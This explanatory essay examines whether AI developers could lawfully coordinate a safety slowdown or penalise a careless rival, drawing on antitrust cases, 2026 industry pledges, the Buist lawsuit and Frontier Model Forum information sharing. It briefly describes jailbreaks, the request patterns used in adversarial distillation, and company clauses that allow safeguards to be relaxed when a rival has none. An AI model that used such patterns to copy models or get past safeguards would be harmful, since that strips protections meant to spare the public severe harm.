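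In an emergency such as eMudhra's, waiting for an appeal would leave users exposed, so a browser maker should block the certificates first and hear complaints afterwards. This risk is a weaker argument against appeals when removal is phased. Entrust had four and a half months between Google's announcement and the cut-off date, which should have been enough for a short review. Browser makers could still object that a panel might force them to accept an authority they considered unsafe, when they and their users would suffer if the panel was wrong.

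An authority that loses its place can apply again. Google requires applicants to meet all the rules for existing members and extra ones for newcomers. Chunghwa said it was working to regain Chrome's trust and expected to finish the necessary changes by March 2026, but Google would decide whether to readmit it.

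## Competition law and industry boycotts

Browser makers can say that each decides for itself whether to drop a certificate authority. Dress manufacturers in the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, by contrast, openly acted together in the 1930s. They refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, until the U.S. Supreme Court (1941) upheld an order to end the boycott.

### A boycott against copied dresses

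Guild members designed fashionable women's clothes, which other manufacturers copied and usually sold for less. Members called this "style piracy" and thought it immoral, but they admitted that neither patents nor copyright protected their designs. According to *The Fashion Originators' Guild of America*, designers had sought new legislation and regulation before they themselves began punishing copyists and shops.

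A designer could register a dress with the Guild, which employed "shoppers" to visit stores and look for copies. Guild tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and other tribunals heard appeals. The Guild sent its members red cards listing the shops that refused to cooperate, and members could not sell to those shops. White cards listed the shops that members could supply.

The Guild also audited its members' books and fined those who sold to a red-carded shop. It fined one member $1,500, the wholesale price of about 140 dresses at $10.75 each, and warned that the next fine would be $5,000. The boycott was a multilateral sanction, since most members had probably never lost a sale to the shop they were refusing to supply. The fines dealt with second-order free riding, in which members leave the punishing to others, much as Flemish merchants had once fined anyone who ignored their guild's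 bans.

In 1936 the Guild's 176 manufacturers sold more than 60 per cent of American women's garments priced at $10.75 or more. Most shops needed some of these dresses, so few could ignore the boycott. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the threat of a boycott.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Guild argued that its boycott was reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, declined to hear much of the Guild's evidence. The Supreme Court agreed with the FTC because the Guild aimed to destroy a rival way of making and selling clothes and had the power to do so. The Court considered it irrelevant that the Guild had not fixed prices. It added that the boycott would have been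 illegal even if every state's law had treated copying designs as a wrong.

The Court also objected that the Guild was acting as a private government, with its own rules and tribunals. This is a problem for industry coalitions, because tribunals and appeals would normally make a punishment fairer. But the Guild also limited the discounts members could give and helped regulate the days on which shops held special sales. These rules had little to do with copying, which makes it harder to believe that the Guild's only concern was dishonest competition.

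### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between firms, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Since almost any contract restrains trade in some way, courts read it to prohibit only unreasonable restraints.

Courts usually apply the rule of reason, under which the person challenging an agreement must first show that it harms competition. The firms can then argue that it also helps competition, for example by lowering costs, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, most notably price fixing, as illegal *per se*, or automatically, because they are so likely to do harm. A firm that has fixed prices cannot defend itself by showing that the prices were fair.

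Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it is rarely a problem for bilateral reputation, where a buyer stops dealing with a supplier that broke a commitment to it. Other buyers who hear of the breach can also leave, as long as each decides independently. They risk violating Section 1 if they agree to leave together, which is what made the punishment effective in the earlier chemical plant example.

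Competition law also makes punishing a member more expensive. People harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses, and any one participant may have to pay the whole amount, a form of collective liability. Leaving the chemical plant cost a partner 9, so charging it 15 for staying would normally make it leave. If joining the boycott also carries a 5 per cent chance of paying 200 in damages, the expected cost of leaving rises to 19, and the partner would rather stay and pay 15. The coalition could raise its charge to 20, but a court might see the boycott as more coercive as a result.

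### Safety standards

Safety was at issue in *Radiant Burners* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, which made a ceramic heating burner, failed twice to get the seal. It alleged that its burner was safer than some approved ones, that rival manufacturers influenced the tests, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

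A lower court had dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court let it go ahead. The Court decided only that the allegations, if true, described a violation, so it did not rule on whether the burner was safe or the tests unfair. Lacking a seal may make a burner harder to sell, but a manufacturer has little chance of selling one that customers cannot use.

In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model safety code that many state and local governments adopted as law. The steel companies and their allies recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, which lost 394 to 390.

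Allied Tube argued that it was trying to influence legislation, which competition law generally allows. The Court rejected this argument because the company had distorted a private standard that directly affected the market. It accepted that such standards can help competition when they are based on expert judgement and the association prevents interested firms from biasing the result. This condition matters for an industry whose members write their own safety rules, since nearly everyone with the relevant expertise may work for one of the competing firms.

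The hardest precedent for a safety coalition to overcome is *Professional Engineers* (1978). An engineers' society prohibited its members from competing on price for projects, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering that might endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition improves safety and quality as well as price. It said that engineers who thought competition was dangerous in their profession had to persuade Congress to make an exception.

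Suppose an agreement costs an industry's customers 50 in higher prices but gives them better service worth 80. The firms can defend it under the rule of reason. Now suppose a second agreement also costs customers 50 but prevents harm worth 500 to people who live near the factories. Society gains far more from the second agreement, but after *Professional Engineers* a court would probably not count the 500, because the benefit comes from limiting competition rather than from improving it. The Court's assumption that competition promotes safety is most plausible when customers care about safety and can judge it for themselves, but a chemical plant's customers may have no reason to pay for its neighbours' protection.

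### Expulsion and fair procedure

In *Silver* (1963), the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to remove their private telephone lines to a nonmember securities dealer. It gave the dealer no warning, explanation or chance to respond. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that the exchange was so dominant that this boycott would have been automatically illegal unless another law protected it. Federal securities law gave the exchange power to discipline members and limit their dealings with outsiders. But the Court in *Silver* would not assume that Congress had meant to protect unfair uses of that power, so the exchange lost.

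Northwest, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, expelled a member called Pacific in 1978 without notice or a hearing. In *Northwest*, the Court held that procedural protections could not make an otherwise automatically illegal boycott legal, and that their absence could not make a lawful expulsion illegal. *Silver* might seem to imply that a boycott is legal if the target gets a hearing, but procedure mattered in that case because the exchange was relying on the securities law.

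After Northwest expelled it, Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same price but no longer got a share of the profits. It had received about $10,000 in its last year as a member, when its sales were around $7.6 million. The Court said that a cooperative needs to enforce reasonable rules, and that courts should apply the rule of reason to an expulsion unless the cooperative has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete.

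Northwest said that Pacific had lost its membership because it had not reported a change of ownership. Pacific said that the other members were retaliating because it also sold wholesale, in competition with the cooperative. The Court thought retaliation would be more troubling. A hearing is therefore still useful as evidence, because a coalition that has recorded its reasons can more easily show that it was enforcing a rule.

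### Boycotts for a good cause

In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., did most of the court-appointed work for criminal defendants who could not afford a lawyer. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. When the city said it could not pay more, about 90 per cent of them stopped taking new cases. Within ten days senior figures in the justice system believed it was close to collapse, and the city agreed to pay $35 an hour.

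In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a boycott by lawyers who represented poor defendants was automatically illegal, because the lawyers were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services until they got a higher price. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees had been unreasonably low and that defendants got better representation after the increase, but this did not change the ruling.

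The lawyers also argued that their boycott was political protest. The Court had earlier protected a civil rights boycott of shops in Mississippi, but it treated the lawyers' boycott differently because they were seeking more money for themselves. They could lobby together for higher fees, but they could not stop work together to get them. Firms that punish a rival over safety might have better motives than the lawyers, but they would usually benefit if the rival lost business, so they would have trouble relying on the civil rights case.

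### Which sanctions are easier to defend

No single feature decides whether a sanction is legal. In *Northwest*, the Court identified several features that earlier illegal boycotts often had, and the other cases suggest a few more.

| Feature | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A supplier or customer | A competitor |
| What the target loses | A benefit it can replace | Something it needs in order to compete |
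| Firms imposing the sanction | A small part of the market | A dominant group |
| Rule | Objective and necessary for a joint project | Vague, or written to suit rivals |
| Decision | Each firm decides separately | Competitors decide together |
| Authority | A law gives the group power to discipline | The firms rely on their own agreement |

The Bangladesh Accord does fairly well by these standards. Clothing brands do not generally compete with the factories they exclude, and they have no obvious interest in having fewer factories to choose from. Independent engineers decide whether a factory has made its repairs. The weak points are that an excluded factory loses many of its customers at once and that the brands are competitors agreeing on where to buy.

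Firms that are unsure whether a joint plan is lawful can ask the US Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2011 the department said it did not intend to challenge a programme that would have steered production of university-branded clothing to factories with better labour conditions. Such a letter gives firms some reassurance, but others can still sue.

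A boycott's target also has to show that it suffered the kind of harm antitrust law covers. X, Elon Musk's social media platform, sued a group of advertisers that it accused of organising a boycott through an industry programme on harmful content. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), the judge found that X had not shown that an antitrust violation had harmed it, even if its revenue had fallen. Advertisers are X's customers, so they have less to gain from weakening it than a rival platform would.

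### Standards agreements in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also restricts agreements between firms. Its examples include agreements that limit production, technical development or investment, which could easily cover a pacing agreement.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, are more permissive towards standards. An agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if any interested firm can take part, the process is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can get access to it on fair terms. But if manufacturers set a standard and then press others not to sell products that fall short of it, the guidelines treat this as an example of an agreement whose purpose is to restrict competition.

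A chapter on sustainability is more flexible. Under it, firms can choose to bind themselves to a common standard but must not force it on firms that stay outside. Participating firms must remain free to adopt a higher standard, and must not share more sensitive business information than the standard requires. Further conditions cover access to the standard and its effect on the market.

Firms can also defend a restrictive agreement by showing that its benefits outweigh the harm to customers. Under the guidelines, they can count some benefits to society if the harmed customers are among those who benefit and gain enough to make up for the harm. In the earlier example, the factories could count part of the 500 if many of their customers lived nearby. AI developers might have a better argument than the factories, because a serious AI accident could harm their own subscribers along with everyone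 else. But the guidelines were not written with AI pacing in mind, and developers would still have to show that a less restrictive agreement could not achieve the same benefit.

### Sharing, slowing and penalising

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to coordinate a slower pace of development. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Competition law treats sharing safety information, agreeing to slow down and agreeing to penalise a company very differently, but the debate that followed often grouped them together as "safety cooperation".

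Sharing safety information is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend under competition law. If one developer finds a way to trick models into helping with a cyberattack, it can warn the others, and each can decide for itself what to do. The American antitrust agencies said in a 2014 statement that firms could properly share technical information about cyber threats. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, this statement could be a model for AI, but it does not settle whether developers can coordinate their pace or release dates. A developer takes more legal risk if its warning about a vulnerability also includes the release date of its next model.

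Companies take a much greater legal risk by agreeing to slow development than by agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. Holland & Knight, a law firm that draws this contrast, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If the court saw the agreement only in that way, the firm says, a safety justification would probably not save it.

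Developers might do better with an agreement that looks like a safety standard. They could agree, for example, that a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself must pass certain tests before release. A company that passed quickly could release its model, whereas a cap on computing power would hold back even the safest company. But a test so demanding that nobody could pass it for a year would have much the same effect as a cap.

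A federal law on joint research offers partial protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and limits damages if the companies notify the government. This would help developers that test models together, but a general slowdown would be difficult to describe as a research project.

An agreement to penalise a developer that races ahead carries the most legal risk, at least if the penalty is a refusal to deal. Google, for example, develops frontier models and rents computing power to other AI companies. Suppose Google and two other developers agreed not to supply computing power or software to a fourth until it slowed down. They would be competitors with a large share of the market, cutting a rival off from something it needed. Their agreement would have nearly all the features that the Court listed in *Northwest*. If Google alone refused to supply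 the fourth company, Section 1 would not apply, though a dominant company can sometimes break other competition rules by itself.

Milder penalties carry less legal risk. Developers that share safety research could expel a member for breaking the group's confidentiality rules, as long as companies don't need membership to compete. An independent tester could publish that a company had failed its test and let customers decide how to respond.

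Developers could also pay deposits that they would lose if they broke the pacing agreement. This would avoid a boycott, but the pacing agreement itself would have to be legal. A court would probably refuse to enforce a penalty under an illegal agreement, so a company might be able to break the agreement and keep its deposit.

### Whether AI companies need an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not have to wait for an exemption to start work. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump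 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Current and former antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out new ones. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also thought existing laws were sufficient.

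These statements are convincing on information sharing, but they don't answer the companies' larger request, because an official can truthfully say that safety collaboration is legal and still believe that a joint slowdown is illegal. None of the four comments addresses a joint penalty against a developer that refuses to slow down.

On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate about whether AI companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. The competition experts who contributed were also sceptical. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at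 all. If so, guidance could explain the limits on a slowdown but could do little to loosen them.

The Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance in September, and the Chamber's contributors were still asking for guidance two months later. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. A company with a specific plan can request a business review letter, for example.

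Guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits, although a judge might find it persuasive. Only Congress could firmly protect companies that impose a joint penalty, and *Silver* suggests that courts would read such a law narrowly. The law would have to specify which penalties it allowed and who could impose them, and a body such as the planned Standards Authority for AI would need to give accused companies a fair hearing. Ferguson's worry about moats would apply most strongly to such a law, since the companies most able to influence the rules would also gain most from excluding a competitor.

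### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, without waiting for the agencies. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026) names them as Charles Buist, Nick Spetsas, Cheyenne Hunt and Christine Bullock. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini throughout the United States.

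The plaintiffs argue that the executives' public statements on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and called for government support. The plaintiffs do not object to a company independently choosing to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

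Plaintiffs first have to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything, and American courts normally require more than similar behaviour by competitors. But an agreement does not have to be secret or written. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the companies later slowed down in ways that made sense only if the others did the same.

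Plaintiffs also have to show what the slowdown cost subscribers. Suppose it made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less each month for six months. Each subscriber would lose $6, and triple damages would make that $18. With ten million subscribers, the total would be $180 million, and a single company might have to pay all of it. The $1 would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

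SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies in the case and invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate. That decision did not settle whether the companies had broken the law.

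AI companies are also facing a lawsuit for not slowing down enough. In November a group of nonprofits asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, citing a state law against unfair business practices, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If the nonprofits won, each company would have to obey the court whatever its rivals did. The court could punish a company that kept going, so no boycott would be needed.

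## What AI developers have done about breaches so far

Frontier developers have made at least four joint promises about safety since 2023, and none includes a penalty for a company that breaks it. There seems to be no public case of developers jointly penalising another developer for a safety breach. The closest they have come is sharing information about rivals that copy their models, which protects their business as well as any safety norm.

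### Four sets of promises

| Promise | Companies | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7, then 8 more | Not settled | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 | Mostly the companies themselves | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | At least 6 took part | Nobody | None |

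In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration, among other things, to make sure their products were safe before releasing them (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (AllSides, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, 2023).

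The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in companies from outside the United States, including Zhipu of China. Each company promised to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so, according to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*.

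This is a strong promise, but each company sets its own limit. Two developers could release equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter framework would have broken its promise. A developer close to its limit could also rewrite its framework. Hadfield and Weingast thought a joint boycott needs a common ruling on what counts as a breach, and this arrangement doesn't provide one.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies' public disclosures against the 2023 commitments. The 16 were the original 15 signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only just over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good reasons not to publish its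 security arrangements, so one that scored zero may still have kept its promise, but outsiders cannot check.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and still ignore its own framework.

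### The White House Accord and the Dumfries House Principles

In August 2026 leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review frontier models, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

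The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they break into other systems, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees it all. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It names no common auditor or standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could apply six different standards.

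*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability with three conditions. Somebody has to be able to see what a company does, a competent body has to be able to make the company explain itself, and that body has to be able to impose consequences. An auditor could meet much of the first condition. But under the Accord, a committee of the company's own board hears the auditor's findings and has to get problems fixed. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest institutional design of the six.

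Nvidia could seriously hurt a defector, because most of the other signatories rely on its chips, but the Accord does not require it to. The government has not taken on enforcement either. Trump set up a task force on AI in October, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord. At its first meeting, the task force planned a system for developers to warn the government about hacks and other failures. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

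On 3 December the task force and the signatories agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January as well, according to a White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one.

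The dates are still an improvement, since they make some breaches easy to prove. Anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. In the chemical industry, independent certifiers checked that members had a management system, but researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

The Dumfries House Principles are much less specific. The Ditchley Foundation published them on 4 December after talks that King Charles III had begun in Scotland. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the launch, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and developers should address "potential existential risks", as ABC News' *King Charles III and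 tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported.

LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that they helped write the principles and that none formally signed. Whether they signed makes little practical difference, because the principles contain no reporting requirement or means of enforcement. The principles state that those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account, but apparently do not specify who should do this. According to the foundation's announcement, carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

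### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, would be the obvious place to start if developers wanted to discipline one another. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Members fund the Forum through fees and supply its board members. The Forum's *Our mission* says that it does no lobbying, and neither does INPO, the nuclear operators' institute.

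To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, which the Forum defines as general-purpose models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to society and publish guidelines for dealing with those risks. It must also support outside research, help fund the Forum for at least three years, and have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a model's release.

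The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in September 2024, explains how a company can join but does not mention suspension or expulsion. The Forum does not seem to publish its bylaws, which might cover the subject, so it is unclear whether it could expel a member that stopped doing safety reviews. The page's membership terms also do not provide for inspections like INPO's, so the other members might not find out that the reviews had stopped.

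In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that the agreement covers.

- Weaknesses in models, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats from people trying to gain access to models or tamper with them.
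- Capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

The agreement also limits how members may use what they learn. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, doing safety research and planning responses to incidents, but not disciplining another developer. If Meta told the others that one of its models had helped testers to design a pathogen, they could use the warning to test their own models, but they would probably break the agreement if they used it to build a case against Meta.

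The Forum defends these limits by arguing, reasonably, that companies will stop sharing if they fear that what they reveal will lead to legal trouble or help their competitors. INPO made a similar argument for keeping its evaluations secret, but the chief executives of INPO's members saw one another's ratings, and its president could take a bad one to a company's board. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the Forum has built the arrangements to continue sharing. The Forum also says that its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security, but it has not described them in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

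Expulsion might be a poor punishment in any case. Suppose a member saves 20 a year by skipping safety tests, and the Forum's warnings save it 5 a year in security costs and spare the public 50 a year in expected harm. If the Forum expels the company, the company is still 15 a year ahead, and its models become more dangerous because nobody tells it about new jailbreaks. The other members would do better to keep sending the warnings and find another penalty. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that three Forum members were planning a separate standards body.

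### Sharing information about copied models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer can ask a strong model many questions and use the answers to train a cheaper model that can do many of the same things. Companies often do this with their own models. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for covertly distilling another company's model, usually in breach of that company's terms of use.

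By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models, particularly by Chinese companies. They aim to detect copying, find out who is responsible and stop them from succeeding. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes the arrangement, relying mostly on unnamed people familiar with it. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and the others declined to comment.

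The companies have not said exactly what they exchange, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) indicates which requests they look for. Some users ask a model to write out its reasoning on hard science problems. Others give it a chain of reasoning to correct, or ask it to grade answers and explain its marks. Each of these requests can be innocent, since a teacher might make the same ones.

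The number of answers a customer collects is one of the better clues to a breach, and it is easier to spot when companies share information. Suppose a developer needs three million answers, and three companies each investigate any customer that collects more than two million. The developer can take one million from each without triggering an investigation. If the companies share their records and can tell that the three customers are the same organisation, they will see the full three million.

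Each company largely decides for itself what to do next. Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude in 2025, and in February 2026 it publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a committee of Congress that same month, and in September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The companies responded separately, each to an injury it says it suffered, so these are cases of bilateral reputation with shared evidence. Google closing a customer's account because that customer had copied Claude would be closer to a multilateral sanction.

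Google would have a selfish reason to close the account, because a customer that has copied one company's model may well copy the next. A Maghribi merchant who turned away a known cheat protected himself in the same way. Google would lose the customer's fees, but US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one of the Hindustan Times' unnamed sources. With so much money at stake, second-order free riding is less of a problem than it would be for a safety norm. The companies have still shared only limited information, because they are unsure how much competition law allows.

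The companies also say that copying is dangerous. A copied model may have much of the original's ability without the safeguards that, for example, stop the original from helping someone create a deadly pathogen. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, after which nobody can withdraw them. An article in Just Security adds that copied capabilities could reach the Chinese military. It also argues that copying weakens the economic basis of American leadership in AI. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* has a similar emphasis, describing the companies as protecting their commercial edge.

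Both motives can be sincere, but the rule the companies are enforcing follows the commercial one more closely. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that people largely regard training on another company's outputs as legitimate unless the aim is to compete with that company. A rival that copied Claude and added excellent safeguards would therefore still break the rule, while a rival that built an equally capable model through its own research, with no safeguards, would not. If the norm were mainly about safety, the companies would be more worried about the second rival.

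The penalty's effect is also uncertain. A company that loses its accounts can try to open new ones under other names. The American companies have not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation, so outsiders cannot tell how much a complete block would slow it. A university laboratory that asks for a lot of step-by-step reasoning might lose its account by mistake, and none of the companies has described a joint appeals process for accused customers.

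### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has none

Some developers' safety policies instead allow them to relax their own precautions in response to a careless rival. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

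Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated the steps it would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should take. Both companies revise these documents often, so the current terms may differ.

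The companies did not write these clauses as punishments, and the clauses would not work well as punishments. Suppose developer A drops its safeguards and gains 10 a year from customers who leave developer B because they are tired of having their requests refused. If B then relaxes its safeguards too and half of those customers return, A is still 5 a year better off than before. If they all return, A is back where it started. B's response would leave A worse off only if A itself minded the extra danger.

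The public is harmed instead, as in Kandori's model, where firms that have seen one defection start to defect against everybody. A developer can reply that it adds little harm, because criminals who want an unguarded model already have one. This may well be true. If developer A's unguarded model causes expected harm of 100 a year, and a second unguarded model from developer B raises the total to 110, B has added only 10.

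But B's decision also changes A's position. While A was the only careless developer, it could have removed all 100 units of harm by restoring its safeguards. Once B has relaxed its own, most of the criminals would move to B's model if A restored its safeguards, and the total would fall only from 110 to 100. So A can now say, as truthfully as B, that it adds only 10, even though the two companies together cause 110.

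OpenAI's conditions would reduce this danger if the company applied them strictly. A public announcement would at least give regulators and customers a chance to object. But OpenAI itself would decide whether its rival's safeguards were comparable, and it would benefit commercially from deciding that they were not. Browser makers have the same conflict of interest when they judge competing certificate authorities, but their mistakes harm a competitor, while a mistake by OpenAI would expose the public to more risk.

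The best argument for such a clause is that a careful company may lose customers and influence to a careless one without making anyone safer. This is a real problem, and penalizing the careless company would reduce it.

### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks developers can improve one another's behaviour without punishment. In a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and benefits from it, which gives competitors a reason to copy it. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this idea helped lead to the founding of Anthropic.

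Most of his evidence concerns recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down that this was why. He writes that once a few recruits had done this, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is a reputation mechanism, and it avoids several of the difficulties that other coalitions have had. An engineer who turns down a job at a less careful company withholds something valuable from it, even though the company hasn't harmed her. She gives up nothing for the group, because she is taking the job she prefers. Companies don't have to agree on anything with their competitors, so competition law is hardly a concern. A company that has fallen behind can repair its reputation at any time by adopting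 the practice.

The pressure is strongest when a practice is visible and fairly cheap. Suppose that publishing safety test results would cost a company 30 a year, and that not publishing them loses it four recruits a year, each worth 10. The company will start publishing, because it would save 40 by spending 30. But if recruits want it to delay a model at a cost of 1,000, it would have to lose 100 of them before a delay was worthwhile. Responsible Care may have had the same limitation, since pressure from other chief executives seems to have done more for accident prevention than for expensive cuts in pollution.

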